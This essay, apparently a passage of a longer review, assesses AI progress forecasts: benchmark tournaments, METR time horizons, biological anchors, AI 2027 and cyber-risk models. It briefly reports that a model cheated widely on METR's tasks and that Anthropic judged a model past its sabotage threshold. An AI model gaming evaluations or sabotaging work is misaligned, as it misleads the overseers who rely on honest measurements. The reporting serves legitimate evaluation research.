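The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges. Progress on altered images was slower than they expected, so they did not underestimate progress on every benchmark. The MATH result is less decisive because the record came from a single model, Minerva, published on the last day of the forecast year. The best score until then was about 7 percent, so if Minerva had appeared a day later, the forecast of 12.7 percent would have been too high.

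Steinhardt had also been surprised, so he published his own forecasts for the second year. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that they held up well. The MATH score rose to 69.6 percent, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score was at the 66th (the 50th is the middle of the forecast). The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

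Steinhardt had also published his reasoning for the MATH forecast. He looked at the overall trend, then listed specific ways models might improve, such as larger size, more training on mathematics and better step-by-step reasoning. He estimated what each would add and thought a total gain of 14 points was easy to imagine, but the actual gain was 18. He had left out the extra general training data that larger models get, and he had expected only some of the listed improvements to happen, but nearly all did.

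This was a decomposed forecast, like Hanson's, but it worked much better. Steinhardt split progress by its causes instead of by subfield, so his list of things to estimate included general improvements such as a larger model. He also forecast only one year ahead, and most of the important methods already existed.

In the first year, Steinhardt believed that AI experts would do worse than Hypermind's forecasters, but in the second he found that they did better. He thinks effort explains part of the difference. His earlier impression came from hallway conversations, while the later forecasts were formal probabilities with a small financial reward. Hanson also collected most of his answers in informal conversations.

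### The persuasion tournament

Those second-year expert forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics and tried to change one another's minds. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened in AI.

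| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were much further off. An event that someone gives a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise of this size would prove nothing. Four surprises in four forecasts are harder to attribute to bad luck, but the forecasts amount to fewer than four independent checks because three concern language models' test scores and two involve competition mathematics.

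The superforecasters' first answers on MATH were lower still. They were 95 percent sure that the best score in 2024 would be below 55 percent, but AI passed that level in 2023. Steinhardt attributes their low forecasts to a failure to anticipate Minerva, or perhaps to hear about it in time. They raised their forecasts considerably in the tournament's final stage, after a few months of argument and news.

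Specialists may simply expect faster progress in their own field, which could explain why the experts forecast AI more accurately even if they understood it no better than the superforecasters did. The same tendency would have hurt them on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

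Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate but still didn't clearly beat the rule. The institute points out that many of the questions suited such rules, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

The organisers wanted to know whether good short-term forecasters hold particular views about long-term dangers, but they found no significant correlation. A forecaster's record on questions like these is therefore little help in choosing between 2030 and 2050 as the date for human-level AI.

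### Newer surveys and panels

By 2025 some forecasters had become much more accurate about test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through a newsletter or social media. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3, announced shortly before the year began, on tests where it set a new record.

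| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

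The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was badly off. Many respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure was months old. Forecasters underestimated a rise in OpenAI's official rating of biological risk. They overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's biggest problem, expecting 2 percent when the result was about 0.6 percent.

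These forecasters expected rapid progress in general. Their median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmarks as those who expected it later, so people can predict next year's scores equally well and still disagree about how much those scores matter.

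The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, along with superforecasters and the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The surveys began in mid-2025, and several of the panel's forecasts already look too slow.

- The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. For 2027 the figure was only 10 percent.
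- On the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, the median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, though the problems change and later sets may be harder.
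- In spring 2026 the panel predicted AI's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI completes at a given success rate. At 80 percent success the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had even closed.

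These examples are not a fair sample of LEAP's questions, because events can show that a forecast was too low years before its deadline but can't show that one was too high until the deadline passes. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance of AI help with a Millennium problem by 2040 above 81 percent, and another quarter put it below 30 percent, so the median doesn't show that some of them anticipated it.

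LEAP has also shown how easily a complicated question can mislead the people who wrote it. It asked its panel to predict what share of members would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a slow, moderate or rapid scenario for AI. The first version of the report said that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. A reader pointed out in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) that someone can be certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose a scenario without giving that scenario a 23 percent chance, and the institute corrected the wording.

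### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

LEAP's dates for general-purpose AI, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, cannot be scored yet. The institute published them in June 2026, before the autumn's results in mathematics. The median expert put a 25 percent chance on 2039 or earlier and a 25 percent chance on 2065 or later, assuming such AI arrives this century. General-purpose AI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that AI has met the definition.

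Panel members rated the impact they expected AI to have by 2040, then rated it again nine months later. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and farming a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Almost three quarters of all participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

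Forecasts on public sites have moved much further, though not always for good reasons. Alexander followed a Metaculus question about a fairly undemanding kind of general AI. The predicted date fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years without any obvious cause, and fell again in spring 2022 after papers that mostly confirmed what people already suspected. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but when their dates swing by decades in both directions, they have probably overreacted at least once.

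AI systems may soon do much of this forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares their forecasts on a broad set of questions. But superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than any other group in the 2022 tournament, so a model that matches them overall may be no better at predicting it.

### Which way of asking did better

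The table compares the main formats. It includes Hanson's question, whose record comes from the subfields examined earlier.

| Format | Accuracy so far | Usual error | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's fraction, extended in a straight line | Very poor for language and analogy, better for robotics | Too slow | Unknown, since he didn't ask the same people again |
| ESPAI fraction, from researchers with shorter careers | Not yet known | Not yet known | Implied date about 14 years earlier in 2023 than in 2016 |
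| ESPAI dates for milestones | Mixed in 2016, poor in 2022 | Too late for text and mathematics, too early for robots | Weak until 2022, somewhat better in 2023 |
| Test scores one year ahead | Poor in 2022, much better in 2023 and 2025 | Usually too low | Quick |
| Tournament probabilities, up to three years ahead | Poor for AI | Too slow | Superforecasters raised their MATH forecasts within months |
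| LEAP | Too early to say, with several forecasts already overtaken | Too slow so far | Small upward changes |

Dates did better than Hanson's fractions in one important way, since the ESPAI's worst date for mathematics was wrong by about three decades rather than centuries. People who name a date can allow for acceleration without explaining it. They can also be too optimistic, as they were about laundry, and in robotics Hanson's pessimism was more accurate.

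But the fraction question was not doomed to ignore evidence. Between the 2016 and 2023 rounds of the ESPAI, the date it implied moved about 14 years earlier, as did the combined HLMI date. (AI Impacts and Grace and colleagues calculated the fraction results slightly differently, so the match is only approximate.)

The one-year forecasts have the best record, but they were also the easiest to make. Someone predicting a score for next December knows the current best score, the recent trend and often which models are about to appear. Hanson's respondents had no such scores to go by. The 2025 survey also attracted enthusiasts who already expected rapid progress, and they might have given larger fractions if they had answered Hanson's question in 2012.

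When forecasters answered matters as much as who they were. Those who answered in 2022 were about to be surprised by ChatGPT, while those who answered in 2025 had seen three years of rapid improvement, so any format would have looked better in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the forecasts that have resolved were not designed to compare formats.

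Nobody has run a trial to settle which question gives better forecasts, how far AI has come or when it will reach human level. An organiser would need several tests with a known starting score and a measured human level, and would randomly ask half of a panel what fraction of that distance AI had covered and the other half when it would cover the rest. If the tests were ones AI is likely to master within two or three years, the organiser could score the forecasts soon enough for the results to be useful. The ESPAI came closest to such a trial, but it asked about human-level AI, so nobody can score its answers yet.

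## Forecasts drawn from measured trends

Hanson asked researchers to judge progress from memory because nobody had measured it consistently over twenty years. Forecasters can now extrapolate from several series of measurements instead. These don't depend on anyone's memory of the early 1990s, but forecasters still have to choose the scale, the shape of the curve and the point that counts as human level.

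### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known series is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes at a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

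METR timed skilled professionals, whom it paid and who had about five years' experience on average, on most of these tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable timings. Each AI system tried every task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

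Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each system's results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *h* is called the 50 percent time horizon because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.86. It then succeeds on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 20 percent of five-hour tasks. Real systems similarly had 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

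The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can run unattended. It also averages very uneven results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release dates and found that the points lay close to a straight line, with the horizon doubling about every seven months (207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240). Extending the line, they expected the horizon to reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

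### The trend in 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). The change in tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made recent progress look faster.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
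| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Horizons grow 3.4-fold a year if they double every 207 days, and about 17-fold if they double every 89 days. The newer models followed the faster trend. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the original trend predicts a record of about five hours in February 2026 and just under seven in May. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February. An early version of Claude Mythos reached at least 16 hours in May, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

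Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast in mid-January that the record would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be under 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her forecast because progress might be speeding up. By early March, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The original trend's five hours is just below that range, so this one measurement is weaker evidence of acceleration than the 12-hour estimate alone suggests.

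By summer, the measurement itself was in doubt. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. R&D World reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, its usual rule, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

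### Limits of the task set

Models improved faster than METR could write harder tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a new model solves nearly every task in the set, METR can't tell from the results whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

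Two outside analyses examined how much the human timings matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in those timings changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's speeds would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. Such errors shift all the models' horizons together, so they affect the trend less than the individual horizons. METR may have hired stronger people for harder tasks, which could bias the trend, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data.

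Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) allowed the relationship between a task's difficulty for AI and the logarithm of the time it takes humans to be curved rather than linear. They found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons after GPT-4 came from models moving through this easier range. Their revised estimates still show horizons growing exponentially.

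Most real work is also less tidy than the tests. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic scorer, and the people it timed had no prior knowledge of the project. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the staff's times would predict. Models also did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, though they were improving at a similar rate on both.

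In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who presented the update, concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Companies can train models on tasks that a program can score, so measuring only such tasks probably overstates how fast other abilities are improving.

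### One scale for many benchmarks

A single benchmark is useful to a forecaster only for a few years, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones score close to 100 percent. Epoch AI joins many benchmarks into one long series, using a method that Ho and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and choose the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores under a formula of this kind:

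score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

The number *a* sets how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

An invented example with *a* equal to 1 shows how to link two benchmarks. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy test, so its capability equals the test's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy test, which puts its capability at 2. It scores 12 percent on a hard test, so that test's difficulty is 4. The latest model scores 50 percent on the hard test, so its capability is also 4. It can be compared with the old model without being run on the easy test, because the newer model was run on both tests.

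One number per model works fairly well because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose in a straight line over time, although their method uses no information about dates. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. (Its later finding that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024 shows that the line didn't stay straight.)

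A straight line on this index assumes something different from a straight line through Hanson's percentages. In the index's formula, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so steady progress on the index can take a benchmark from 5 percent to 95 percent quite suddenly. The units are still a choice, however. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units in the way a thermometer does, so a benchmark can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. The index at least gives its users a common scale, instead of the private ones Hanson's respondents used.

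### From the index to real work

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent of that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models roughly tie on the index. The models often stuck with their first attempt at a research task and had trouble identifying the key findings.

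This was one organisation's work, and a different employer might have ranked the two models the other way round. The gap still shows that a single number can leave out a lot. If the index can't predict which of two current models is better at a research group's work, forecasters should be wary of using it to predict the year models can replace the group.

Some forecasters convert index scores into time horizons to get around the limits of METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside their companies. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies based their figures on how long tasks take experienced staff, the difference METR found between contractors' and maintainers' completion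 times would account for a factor of 5 to 18, leaving OpenAI's gap at a factor of roughly 2 to 7. Naam also found that the gap was widening, which a fixed difference in timing can't explain.

### Biological anchors

Cotra had made a more ambitious forecast in 2020, while GPT-3 was the most advanced language model. Her report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, one able to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It then asked when somebody could afford that much. Cotra split the problem into four parts:

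- the computation required, measured in the operations a computer performs
- how much companies would be willing to spend
- how quickly computation would get cheaper
- how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed

Cotra's anchors were guesses at how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. One started from the computing capacity of a human brain. Another estimated all the computation in the brains of every animal in evolutionary history at 10^45 operations, compared with about 10^23 to train GPT-3. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into a forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

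Critics attacked the anchors most, but these turned out to matter less than the fourth part, the estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, draws on a report card by John Crox that replaced the model's growth rates with Epoch AI's later data. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices had been close. But Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the measured rate was 200 percent. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold they had forecast.

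A simplified version of the model shows how much this changes the date. It assumes that the required computation is 10^12 times what GPT-3 used and that effective compute grows at a constant rate from 2020.

| Growth rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3-fold | 13.1 | 2033 |
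| All corrected | 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress accounts for nine of the ten years. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's full model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 70 percent a year, well below the rate Epoch AI later measured. Cotra lowered it further, partly because she thought a transformative model might need separate progress on vision, language and motor control. Hanson had made a similar assumption, that each subfield has to make its own advances, and in both cases the assumption made the forecast too slow.

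The retrospective counts the corrected model as a success because 2030 matches current opinion, but current opinion could also be wrong. The rate of algorithmic progress is also still very uncertain. Epoch AI's more recent best guess, a tenfold gain each year, would bring the simplified forecast forward to late 2027. A twofold gain, at the bottom of its 80 percent range, would give 2034, and a fiftyfold gain, at the top, would give 2025.

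Cotra let readers change her assumptions, but the published model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that the model treated important rates as single values instead of ranges. A range for algorithmic progress that included 200 percent would have shown readers how much the forecast depended on the number Cotra had studied least.

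### A benchmark plus gaps

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Its timing rested on forecasts of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the programming of a leading AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. In one method, the forecasters first estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, the test of machine learning research. They then listed what such an AI would still lack, including the ability to handle much longer projects, work in large and complicated codebases, and manage without quick feedback. They estimated how long it would take to close each gap, added up the times, and shortened the total because they expected AI to speed up the research.

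Only the beginning of this forecast comes from measurement, and the forecaster has to judge the gaps. Forgetting a gap will make the predicted date too early, while counting gaps separately will make it too late if a single improvement closes several of them.

The blogger titotal attacked the mathematics in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). A main target was the assumption, which the forecasters considered quite likely, that time horizons grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

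10*D* × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months.

The total never exceeds 10*D*, however large *n* gets. If *D* is four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months from any starting point. An AI with a horizon of one hour reaches one working month in about 22 months, and one with a horizon of one second takes about 35. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter adds only 13 months, so the forecast depends very little on what AI can do now. Titotal also objected that several curves fit the few available data points about equally well but give very different dates.

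Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI that can match people on tasks of any length has no finite horizon, so a series that ends in such an AI must at some point grow faster than an exponential. This is a good argument that growth will eventually speed up in this way, but it doesn't show that the speedup has begun or that 10 percent is the right figure. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old method with a model of the research process, which forecast the full automation of coding a few years later than the old method had. Its forecasters have since moved their dates earlier again.

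The scenario predicted faster early progress on benchmarks than occurred. Commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that it forecast a SWE-bench Verified score of 85 percent by late summer 2025, when the best was about 75. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9 percent. The faster-than-exponential curve also put the 80 percent time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes that August, and the early version of Mythos reached about three hours in spring 2026.

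However, the *AI 2027* scenario may have underestimated the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI), summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

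The AI Futures Project still relies heavily on time horizons. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the project has called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That may be true, but Naam found that the original scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report from their own work.

### A percentage score for general intelligence

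*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes an "AGI Score", the modern measure most like Hanson's fraction. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 percent, taken from a long-established theory of human intelligence. The tests resemble those that psychologists give to people.

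| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

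GPT-5 came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4 and its total score was 30 points higher. At that rate, the last 43 points would take another 3.4 years, until early 2029. This forecast makes the same linear assumption as Hanson's and also depends on the starting point. If we count from 1956, when AI research got its name, the field took 69 years to cover 57 percent of the distance and would need another 52, until 2077.

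The extrapolation looks even worse when done separately for each ability. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, which accounted for a third of the earlier gain and can't add any more. Three other abilities didn't improve at all between the two models, and they account for 23 of the 43 missing points. If that trend continued, they would never reach 10 percent each, and AGI under this definition would never arrive. A single advance in long-term memory could overturn that conclusion, much as general language models overturned the forecasts for Hanson's subfields.

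Hendrycks and colleagues don't make any of these extrapolations. They say the score measures both rapid progress and the substantial gap that remains, and doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects. It deliberately excludes physical skills. They also describe the framework as a set of abilities to test, so testers can use the best tests available at the time.

The total is debatable even as a measure of the present. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system can score 9 points for speed while being unable to store any new memories, and doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent. This is possible because, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes, the score is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together before taking a root,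 would give GPT-5 zero. Choosing between the two means is like choosing between the median and the slowest subfield in Hanson's calculation, and again the scores don't determine which choice is right.

### Measured trends and remembered fractions

Mistakes about where AI stands today shift a forecast much less when it comes from an exponential trend than when it comes from Hanson's formula. A researcher who said their subfield had come 4 percent of the way instead of 5 moved Hanson's date by a century. If METR's horizons are wrong by a factor of 2.3, the date for any longer horizon moves by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months at the original rate. Mistakes about the growth rate matter more to a trend forecast than mistakes about the starting point. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours, a horizon of one working month arrives in April 2028 if horizons double every 207 days, but in January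 2027 if they double every 89 days.

| Method | What somebody measured | What the forecaster extends or adds | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's fraction | Nothing, since researchers judged from memory | The average pace of twenty years | Far too slow for language and analogy, better for robotics |
| METR's time horizon | Success on software tasks with known human times | The doubling time | Original trend too slow by 2026, and measurements unreliable above 16 hours |
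| Epoch AI's index | Scores on many benchmarks | A line on a shared scale | Progress sped up in 2024, and a tie hid a 17-point difference in real work |
| Biological anchors | Computation, prices, spending and the efficiency of image recognition | Growth rates, up to a guessed requirement | Close on spending and hardware prices, much too slow on algorithms |
| *AI 2027* | Benchmark scores and time horizons | A curve, then a guess for each gap | Too fast on benchmarks in 2025, perhaps too slow on AI research in 2026 |
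| AGI Score | Ten abilities in two models | Nothing, unless a reader draws the line | No forecast to score |

Forecasters also find out much sooner when a forecast based on a measured trend is going wrong. Cotra knew within two months that her forecast for 2026 was probably too low, whereas Hanson still held to his estimate seven years later. But to predict when general-purpose AI will arrive, forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon, or how much computation, is enough, and they can't get that from any of these series. The series also don't measure physical skill, so forecasters can't use them to predict when a robot will be able to fold laundry.

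## Forecasts of dangerous capabilities that are built from parts

AI developers and governments want to know when AI will make it much easier to carry out a cyberattack or start an epidemic. They can't learn this from time horizons or capability indexes, so forecasters usually separate the dangers by domain, such as biology or hacking, and then break a harmful act into stages. Like Hanson's survey, this lets specialists answer questions about what they know. It can also fail in the same way, if one general improvement makes AI better at many of the parts at once.

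### Thresholds for each domain

Most leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do if a model has them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, goes through four such thresholds:

- **Known weapons:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
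- **New weapons:** it can significantly help groups such as expert teams to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19.
- **Sabotage:** people rely on the model so much, and give it so much access, that its own misbehaviour could make a later catastrophe more likely.
- **Automated research:** it can replace the company's researchers or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had crossed the sabotage threshold but not the thresholds for new weapons or automated research. It could not easily tell whether the model had crossed the known-weapons threshold, and applied the safeguards anyway.

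*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) objects that thresholds in frameworks of this kind measure abilities rather than the resulting harm, so a company can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk. It also objects that testing abilities one at a time ignores how they combine. The 2026 version of Anthropic's policy partly addresses these objections by putting more weight on the overall level of risk.

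The thresholds also had little to do with the most important decision about Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept the model from general release largely because of its hacking skills, which the company had tested separately. The system card notes that the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model.

### Multiplying along the stages

Murray and colleagues, several of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate the harm itself. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. In each model, the expected yearly damage is the product of four factors:

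damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by half, the damage grows about fivefold (1.5^4 ≈ 5.06), to about $101 million. Errors in the estimates compound in the same way if they all go in the same direction.

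Murray and colleagues divided each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve at each point. They assumed that an attack succeeds only if every stage does, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage. They then asked how each factor would change if AI could solve progressively harder problems from two tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws.

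The estimates came from a Delphi study, in which experts answer privately, discuss their answers and then answer again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part, and superforecasters led the discussion between the two rounds. For each factor and each level of AI performance, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. A single attack model could require 50 sets of these numbers. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them. Each draw used one expert's answers throughout, so if an expert was pessimistic about every stage, the total reflected that.

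The nine experts covered only one of the nine attack models, ransomware against smaller companies. For the other eight, a language model simulated five experts. On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The experts' and the language model's estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The experts also made odd mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked it.

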